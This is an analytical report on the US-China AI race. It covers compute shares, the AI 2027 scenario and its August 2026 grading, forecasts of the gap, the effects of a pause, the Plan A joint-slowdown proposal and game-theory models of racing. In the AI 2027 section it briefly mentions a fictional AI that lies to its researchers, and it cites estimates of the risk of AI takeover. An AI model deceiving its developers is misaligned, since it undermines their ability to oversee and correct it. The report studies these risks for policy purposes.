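A war over Taiwan would delay AI, because nearly all advanced AI chips come from there. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year. If new chips stopped arriving and the existing ones kept running, the computing expected over the next year would take about a year and a half, and the computing expected over the next two years would take five. A milestone two years away could therefore slip by three years. Better algorithms would shorten the delay, and chip failures would lengthen it. Chinese developers would lose their smuggled and rented Nvidia chips too, but they would keep SMIC's factories on the mainland.

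### The scenario *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the idea of a race with China in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and urged American labs to guard their secrets. He also argued that a lead of a year or two would leave time to make superintelligence safe, but a lead of a month or two would not. The current gap is between those, at roughly four to eight months.

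*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind and China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute. China's leader then begins to nationalize the country's AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model.

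Later in AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the scenario branches on whether the company carries on or goes back to a weaker model. The evidence at that point is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. China therefore affects the date mainly by making a slowdown look dangerous when it might do the most good.

### Why China trails by three to six months

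Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied that China's lag depends mostly on how much compute a single project controls.

| Share of the world's AI compute | When written | In the scenario, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 75% |
| China | 15% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 10% |
| Leading American company | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Leading Chinese developer | About 1% (DeepSeek) | 10% |

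The United States has five times China's compute but divides it among many companies. If China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project, that project has between half and two-thirds as much compute as the leading American company.

By a rough calculation, these shares could produce a lag of a few months. The *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading American company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. A rival with two-thirds as much compute, growing at the same rate, would reach any given level four months later, and a rival with half as much would reach it seven months later. These lags are close to the three to six months in the scenario. If the leading Chinese developer had a tenth as much, it would be almost two years behind in compute.

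The AI Futures Project doubts that China's large supply of engineers will help make up for its missing chips. One reason is that companies constantly learn one another's methods, which keeps any lead in algorithms small. Another is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the project's model of AI-driven research, a talent pool 1,000 times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold. The project concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on this scale.

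That conclusion goes too far. If research speed rises as a fixed power of talent, the exponent that turns 1,000 into 25 is about 0.47. Doubling the talent would then speed up research by 38 percent, and quadrupling it would nearly double the speed. Suppose compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53. A Chinese project with twice the talent and half to two-thirds of the leader's compute would do research about as fast as the leader. With only a tenth of the compute, it would be 40 percent as fast. Talent could matter a good deal if China pooled its chips, but it would not make up for leaving them scattered. China also may not have twice the talent, since American companies recruit worldwide.

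### How the premises have held up

The AI Futures Project's assumption about China's total compute has been fairly accurate. It assumed a 15 percent share, and current estimates put the share at around 10 percent, or 12 percent including rented chips.

The scenario's premise about concentration has not held so far. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described domestic chips in 2025 as fragmented across various developers, and no merger has followed, which fits Beijing's emphasis on adoption. The scenario also required the share of the AI compute that China uses going into AGI development to rise from 20 percent in late 2024 to 90 percent by the end of 2027.

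Yet Chinese models stayed about as close to the frontier as the scenario predicted, probably thanks to published methods, efficient engineering and learning from American models. The correct forecast is less reassuring for Washington than it looks, because if Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier while their chips are scattered, a merger could bring them closer than the scenario allowed. A merger would help less if they owe most of their progress to copying, since more chips wouldn't give them more to copy.

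### Do later timelines favor China?

The AI Futures Project conceded that China would be in a strong position if AI took off only in the 2030s, because by then China might make large numbers of its own chips and would still have more spare electricity. The project expected significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, and independence only in the late 2030s if enforcement became strict.

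The claim depends heavily on lithography machines, which project a chip's pattern onto silicon with light. Advanced "immersion" deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make 7-nanometer chips, the best China now produces. Finer patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will support large-scale chip production.

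One method measures how long the global industry took to get from its first serious work to commercial production, then adds that time to the date China's effort began. The other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and counts the years ASML took to get from that machine to commercial production.

| Method | 7-nanometer chips with Chinese DUV machines | Chips with Chinese EUV machines |
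|---|---|---|
| Time since the effort began | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Stage of the latest prototype | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Both methods rely on ASML's history alone, and China may move faster than ASML did. China knows which approaches failed, employs former ASML engineers and has a state chip fund with $48 billion to invest. But ASML had the world's best suppliers of lasers and optics, and chipmakers willing to test its machines. Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's work better.

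News from July suggests that the DUV dates could be too late. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. Even after a machine is built, large-scale chip production can take years. ASML shipped a DUV machine capable of 7-nanometer work in 2015, and its customer TSMC began commercial production at that level in 2018.

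Chinese planners seem to expect a similar wait. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, they think it will take ten years to catch up in chips, and they accept having somewhat weaker models until then.

Later timelines favor China, but "the 2030s" is too broad. If AI takes off in 2031, China will probably still be short of chips. The claim that a later takeoff favors China is much more convincing for one after about 2035. Even then, better chips would not guarantee a Chinese victory. One reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario, objected that it exaggerates how easily China could use its industrial lead to push the United States aside, much as *Situational Awareness* exaggerates the American position.

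### The August 2026 grading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with what had happened so far.

| Prediction for mid-2026 | Verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Basically right |
| China has 12% of the world's AI compute | Still a reasonable estimate |
| Beijing starts to merge its AI companies into a national project | No sign of it |
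| The leading American company can keep out organized criminals and rogue employees | Not yet |
| Overall pace of progress | 70–90% of the scenario's |

The graders based their verdict on the lag partly on Epoch AI's estimate of four months, which they suspected was too low. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, so if the gap had held at four months, a comparable Chinese model should have existed by early August, but they saw none. They acknowledged that they were not China experts. They left one prediction about China ungraded, on the compute budget of its largest AI company, because they had too little data.

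The AI Futures Project graded its own work, so its results call for some caution, though it reported clear misses as well as successes. Its estimate of the overall pace depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

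The grading provides little evidence about whether fear of China speeds up American AI. Progress came fairly close to the scenario's pace without a Chinese national project, which suggests that this pace did not require one. In the scenario, the theft of OpenBrain's model and the decision about slowing down happen in 2027, so the predictions about how China affects American choices are still untested.

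### The AI Futures Model and its fastest-pace assumption

The AI Futures Project makes its numerical forecasts with a separate tool, the AI Futures Model. The original version estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In August the forecasters added two more methods. One is based on the leading AI company's revenue. The other, their favorite, is based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

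In a simplified version of the uplift method, *u* is the uplift and *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. *u* − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this gives a forecast arrival date of about May 2028.

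The inputs are rough. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves it.

The uplift method doesn't treat China as a separate developer, but Chinese progress could still affect its result by changing the inputs. For example, Chinese techniques could help American companies improve their coding tools. If that shortened the doubling time from 5 months to 4.5, the Automated Coder would arrive two months earlier.

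The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published slightly earlier forecasts on 16 August 2026, and medians within the team ranged from 2027 to 2030. The August update was still the project's latest as of 24 November.

In the August update, the forecasters also said that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously been vague about whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The forecast therefore wouldn't be wrong if a treaty or pause delayed AI, and it doesn't depend on whether fear of China makes a pause less likely. A realistic date also requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last, which readers have to add themselves.

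### If the United States paused

Suppose all American developers stop improving their models for *P* months, while Chinese developers carry on. Let *g* be the forward-looking gap, in months, when the pause begins. Suppose also that the United States would have needed another *m* months to reach transformative AI, and that China would also need *m* months once it had caught up.

The United States then reaches transformative AI after *m* + *P* months and China after *m* + *g*. Without the pause, the world's first transformative AI would have arrived after *m* months, so the pause delays it by the smaller of *P* and *g*.

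The result changes if *g* is the backward-looking gap. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about 5 months and a forward-looking gap of about 11. With a 12-month pause, the backward-looking gap gives a delay of 5 months, and China arrives 7 months before the United States. The forward-looking gap gives a delay of 11 months, and China arrives one month before the United States. Using the backward-looking gap would therefore make the pause look less than half as effective as it is.

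The range around the 11-month estimate, 8.7 to 14.4 months, is wide enough to change which country arrives first. China arrives first by about three months at the low end, while at the high end the United States keeps its lead and the world gets the full 12-month delay.

This calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

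The calculation can include this dependence. If a share *s* of China's pace comes from American progress and disappears when the pause begins, China needs (*g* + *m*)/(1 − *s*) months in total. The table shows how long a 12-month pause would delay the world's first transformative AI if it was originally 12 months away.

| Share of China's pace that comes from the US | *g* = 5 | *g* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
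| None | 5 months; China first | 11 months; China first |
| 20% | 9 months; China first | 12 months; US first |
| 40% | 12 months; US first | 12 months; US first |

With *g* = 5, the United States stays first if more than 29 percent of China's pace comes from American progress. With *g* = 11, about 4 percent is enough. This dependence has such a large effect because it slows Chinese developers both while they catch up and later, when they have to make new advances themselves.

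In practice China would not lose the American contribution at once, because its companies could keep learning from existing American models until they matched them. Even if Chinese companies did not slow down before then, the United States would stay first with *g* = 5 if 37 percent of China's pace depended on American progress. The AI Futures Project's own figures imply that the share is between a third and two-thirds, although part of that range may only reflect the difference between backward- and forward-looking gaps. Nobody has measured the share directly. mtslive, who also suggests that an American pause might slow both countries, calls the argument speculation and wants researchers to start collecting the data.

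A pause could be far less effective if Beijing used it to merge China's compute, or if Chinese spies stole the best American model and so reduced *g* to almost zero. The AI Futures Project cites the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, because companies with poor security may be racing to build models that China can take immediately. A pause spent on better security could leave the United States with a larger lead than before.

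Companies could keep earning money during a pause. In the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, they spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder version reserves 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they must publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. This option makes a unilateral slowdown less risky than a fixed 12-month pause, but it also limits the delay to roughly a year.

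### Plan A: a joint slowdown with China

A longer delay would need China's cooperation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers think people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it.

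Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that inspectors from both countries could audit. The plan estimates that governments could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

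The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AI systems would spend the following years working on how to make superintelligence safe. The plan doesn't aim for a much longer delay, partly because arms-control agreements tend to break down and partly because better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI in secret.

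Companies would also have to publish their AI research, which would make cheating easier to detect and let others catch up. To discourage either side from building up chips and then breaking the agreement, the two governments would be able to destroy the data centers built under it. Some Chinese data centers would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia.

China would have reason to accept, because its leaders may also fear losing control of AI and because, since China is behind, an enforced tie would be better for it than the likely result of a race.

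In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the proposed agreement suits neither the US nor China. It appeals to China by offering access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions the US is least likely to make. If the agreement instead preserved a clear American lead, China would see it as containment. Friedman writes that inspections can show whether a country is complying but can't make compliance worthwhile. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

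Whether Washington should accept Plan A depends largely on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. In a simple model, winning is worth 1, a tie 0.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that doesn't end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, so the agreement, counted as a tie, is worth 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.425. Racing is worth less only if its risk of catastrophe exceeds about 47 percent. The AI Futures Project used 75 percent as an example of the risk of AI takeover at full speed, and at that level Plan A is clearly better. An official who puts the risk at 10 percent would value the race at 0.72 and refuse the agreement.

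On the same assumptions, China gains from the agreement at any level of risk because it would probably lose the race. That supports the AI Futures Project's view of Beijing's interests, but the calculation leaves out the burden of foreign inspections and the loss of control over military research, which are Friedman's main reasons for doubt. He also thinks an American president would need longer than the plan assumes to reorganize private companies and satisfy Congress, the courts, and allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

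The plan's writers don't expect it to happen either. According to Friedman, they give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of being adopted and estimate a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The chance that it is adopted and avoids both outcomes for a decade is therefore 2 to 8 percent. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range for adoption, 5 to 20 percent, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate.

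Even a 10 percent chance of Plan A would hardly change a median forecast for superintelligence. If the plan rules out superintelligence before 2040, the median moves from the date when the fast forecast reaches 50 percent to the date when it reaches 56 percent. The average date would move much more, by about a year if the plan delayed superintelligence by ten years.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This avoids an early grand bargain but relies on an American lead large enough to make the first step safe. Friedman prefers to begin with narrow obligations that both sides could reverse, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for specific dangers. Either approach could include IFP's suggestion that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability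 and prepare ways to verify them.

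## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and insiders' estimates

Whether the United States could safely slow down first depends on how large its lead will be in a few years, and no benchmark can measure that in advance. Analysts can ask informed people for estimates instead, though few surveys have done so. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, the only insider to give a percentage estimated a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years.

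### The panel at AGI-Next

Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted the AGI-Next summit on 10 January. According to ChinaTalk's translation, moderator Li Guangmi asked four panelists how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to change first.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba called this "a dangerous question" and said that speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 percent, which he called "already very optimistic". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports his answer as less than 20 percent, but the transcript is the better source.

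Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China. Customs data suggest it has about seven times as much, so he was either exaggerating or thinking of the leading companies. He also saw a small chance that scarcity would force Chinese engineers to invent something, perhaps by designing a model and its chip together. Alibaba had already missed one such opportunity in 2021, when its chip team asked him whether AI models would still use the same basic architecture in three years, the time the team needed to bring out a chip. He couldn't tell them, and he now regrets not pushing them harder, because the architecture stayed the same.

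Tang Jie of Z.ai gave no number but warned that the gap "might still be widening". He argued that strong open-weight releases had made Chinese developers feel they had overtaken the Americans, whose best models are mostly closed. Chinese models did lead other open-weight models at the time, but comparing only open-weight models left out most of the best American ones. Tang also saw a gap in research at company laboratories. He placed his hopes in younger researchers who take more risks and in a better business environment, which he said the government could help create.

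Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He argued that Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he said China would need its own lithography machines and better software for its chips, more business customers willing to pay for AI, and more researchers willing to work on unproven ideas. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI. The fourth panelist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, pointed out that China had caught up quickly on the internet too, but he didn't give a probability either.

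Chinese executives have reasons to understate their position. Modesty supports their requests for chips and money (Li closed the panel by calling for more of both) and might make American officials less inclined to tighten controls. But they also had reasons to sound confident. Z.ai and MiniMax had together raised over $1 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange that week, and a founder who tells new shareholders that the gap may be widening speaks against his own interest. Lin clearly felt he was expected to be upbeat. Their caution is therefore fairly credible, although they spoke six months before Kimi K3 came out and might answer differently today.

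Outside analysts had reached a similar view. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute, and found no clear Chinese lead in any of them. The company judged China unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030, though Chinese models might be ahead at times or in some fields.

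American insiders tend to make their forecasts depend on policy. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 and argues that America and its allies mostly need to avoid squandering the advantage they already have. Since the company campaigns for the chip controls that would protect this advantage, the scenarios are better read as an argument for those controls than as a neutral forecast.

### Forecasting platforms and betting markets

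The most direct question about the American lead, Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), asks how large the US lead will be on several AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It opened in June 2025 and had only 11 forecasters by November, so the median can shift noticeably when one or two of them change their minds. The question also compares the United States with every other country combined, so a strong European model could shorten the lead without any Chinese progress.

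Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, gave a 73 percent chance, with a range of 65 to 80 percent, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Sentinel described this as the level of Claude Fable. K3's preliminary score was 155.5 in July, and scaling01's trend line for Chinese models should pass 160 in late January and reaches 161 in early March. Sentinel's forecast is therefore close to what the trend implies, with some allowance for delay. One of its forecasters said that China may be delayed because it can't get enough chips.

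In April, Sentinel's forecasters expected an open-source model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos by 15 December 2026 on average, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. Their later forecast gave a 73 percent chance by March, which is compatible with roughly even odds by December. When a reader asked whether they had become more pessimistic, Sentinel replied that the two forecasts were consistent. The December date is now days away. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in some simulated cyberattacks, but these cover only one skill.

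In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus forecast of a 79 percent chance that an American organization would train a model using at least 10^27 computing operations before June 2027, and a 55 percent chance that a non-American one would.

The second figure now looks much too high, at least for China. Rough estimates put K3's pre-training at 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations, which is 50 to 100 times lower. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the largest known Chinese data center would need about nine months to perform 10^27 operations, and only six months remain. The American figure may also be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. The forecasters seem to have overestimated both how fast training runs would grow everywhere and how close other countries were to the United States.

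Betting markets on which company has the best AI model need a rule for deciding the winner, and the easiest is to use a public leaderboard. The price is then a forecast of that leaderboard's ranking on a particular day, so it has all the leaderboard's faults and excludes unreleased models. These markets are also easy to misread on China because they list companies rather than countries. If three Chinese companies each trade at 4 percent, none looks like a serious contender, but together they imply a 12 percent chance that a Chinese company will have the best model.

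### How past forecasts turned out

In 2023, analysts commonly put Chinese models two to three years behind. They had good reason to think the gap was large, since The Next Web (2026) reports that the best American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. But the largest gap Epoch AI measured between 2023 and the end of 2025 was 14 months, so even the low end of the analysts' estimate was at least ten months too long. On Arena, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, less than two years after those benchmark results.

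In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated a gap of three to six months and thought it was shrinking. The estimate was reasonable given its main evidence, ratings of the same kind as Arena's, but somewhat too favorable to China on broader measures. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months and a minimum of four, and METR's tests put that month's version of R1 six to seven months behind. The gap has not clearly shrunk since then, as K3 was still three to seven months behind on the ECI. Recorded Future was right that a Chinese model might lead in some fields, as K3 took first place in front-end coding.

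A better-known prediction came from the State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital. It predicted in October 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this prediction as correct because of the same result, K3's first place on Arena's web-development board in July.

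That grade is generous. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, published before the grading, had said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". It required the winning model to show broad capability and keep its lead after routine leaderboard updates. K3 ranked only third on Artificial Analysis's overall index in July and ninth by mid-September, so the prediction failed by this standard. K3 did meet the looser version announced by Air Street Press (2025), which predicted only that a Chinese lab would top "a global leaderboard".

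State of AI Report (2026) gives its 2025 predictions a score of 45 percent, counting partial successes as half, but the score would be 35 percent if the leaderboard prediction were graded a miss. The report says its misses are more often early than wrong. For example, it predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year, which happened in 2022. A Chinese lead on a broad leaderboard could also arrive late, but none of the nine predictions for 2027 is about Chinese developers.

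An earlier State of AI prediction was more accurate. The 2024 report forecast that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and R1 did so within months. R1's leads were tiny, such as 79.8 percent to 79.2 percent on a mathematics competition, and o1 stayed ahead on other tests.

Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. They underestimated Chinese developers in 2023, while several forecasts made after R1 slightly overestimated them. *AI 2027* forecast a lag of three to six months, which its writers judge has held up well. One possible explanation for the errors is that R1 corrected an old prejudice, but forecasters then used it as their new reference point even though it appeared when the gap was unusually small. There are too few forecasts to establish this, particularly since their apparent accuracy depends on which index analysts use to score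 them.

Forecasting the gap between the two countries is also a different skill from forecasting AI progress, because someone who misjudges progress in both by the same amount can still be right about the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

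### Do expert surveys ask about China?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. One survey covered security and geopolitics, but LEAP's published findings on AI timelines, AI research and catastrophic risk include no question about how China's AI compares with America's.

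The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the timelines survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Either a Chinese or an American system could qualify, so the answers don't show which country the experts expect to build one first.

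Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report that had treated answers to such a question as ordinary probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophic risk, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers China only briefly. It reports even odds that "a major government" will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but only the United States, Britain and the European Union qualify as major governments, so a Chinese restriction would not count. China also appears in the survey as one of two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

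Some panelists do mention China, but on a different subject, AI's use of American electricity. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which drew on 277 experts, some who expected high consumption pointed to Chinese investment in data centers and a possible arms race over power. Several who expected lower consumption noted that DeepSeek's models seemed to need less electricity.

In another survey, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's analysis shows that the survey's questions covered benchmarks, the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, revenue and American public opinion. None was about China, and the revenue question included only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

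### Did R1 or K3 move timelines?

These surveys show no sign that either model changed the experts' dates, but their timing would have made a change hard to detect. In mid-2025, several months after R1 came out, LEAP first asked experts to rate AI's impact on society by 2040. It repeated the question in spring 2026, before K3 came out. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale on which 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Neither model came out between the two surveys, so neither can have caused the rise by surprising the panel.

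The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts more often and explains the changes. In early 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, citing, among other reasons, a new version of METR's time-horizon data and results from newly tested models such as Google's Gemini. In its August update, a month after K3, it moved the dates only slightly.

Even a real effect could be too small for a survey to detect. If Chinese research brings a milestone forward by two months, as in the earlier example of faster algorithmic progress, the change is not noticeable in a forecast where the middle half of the probability covers 26 years. To detect it, researchers would have to survey the same people just before and just after a major Chinese release and ask them to explain any change in their forecasts. Even then, K3 might have changed forecasts little, because its ECI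 score was almost exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

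## Formal models of racing and historical cases

How rivals behave depends on how close they think the race is. In game theorists' simple models, each rival chooses between moving fast and taking precautions, and a close race between enemies is usually the most dangerous. Historical cases are less tidy, because governments have acted on badly wrong estimates of a rival and often carried on after learning that the estimates were wrong.

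### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

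A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

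- Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
- Overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ, the follower's own chance of success.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that is more careful than Δ/*e* therefore loses the race, and one that is less careful runs risks it doesn't need to. In equilibrium, when neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, the leader wins with a safety level of

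*s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With enmity of 0.6, a gap of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of about 0.17 and an 83 percent chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could take complete precautions with the larger gap, and the chance of disaster with the smaller gap would fall to 67 percent.

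Both teams would prefer a safer race. With enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's payoff from racing is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.4. But the follower would then be tempted to cheat, since it could overtake a completely safe leader by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.7, which would raise its payoff from 0.4 to almost 0.7.

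### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity of 0.6:

| μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
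|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it mostly takes precautions. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners. If rivals' capabilities stay secret, a team that cuts corners wins only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. If capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners when they see that their capabilities are close. Close races also become rarer as μ grows, but more slowly, so public information is more dangerous than secrecy when μ is above about 1.6.

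Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI move the two countries from the table's third column toward its fourth. In the model, such estimates aren't always harmful, because one that reveals a wide gap lets the leader be more careful, while one that reveals a narrow gap pushes the leader to be less careful. But nobody knows how to convert a lag of four to eight months into a value of Δ.

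It also isn't obvious which rival's gap matters most. The two best developers are often both American, and in the model the leader worries most about the runner-up because Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams. If enmity differs, the same reasoning limits the leader's safety to the smallest Δ/*e* among its rivals, so a distant but very hostile Chinese competitor could matter more than a close American one. For example, an American rival 0.05 behind, with enmity of 0.1, would allow a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese rival 0.3 behind, with enmity of 0.9, would allow only 0.33.

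The result depends on several strong assumptions. The higher score always wins, the winner takes the whole prize, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Teams can't change their capabilities, negotiate or wait to see what the other does.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the better score always wins. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

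1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how much the states' scores, rather than luck, determine who wins the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. When *m* is low, skipping precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states have less reason to do it.

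Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, tracking a rival's progress would reduce risk early in a technology's development but could increase it near the end. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make states take unnecessary risks.

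AI in 2026 has features of both stages. Companies can predict fairly well how much additional compute will improve their models, which makes the race more decisive, but new methods such as long reasoning have changed the pace abruptly. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether publishing the size of the gap between the two countries is dangerous today.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since American and Chinese companies both release powerful models long before anyone has won. In such a race, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it was already close to complete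 safety.

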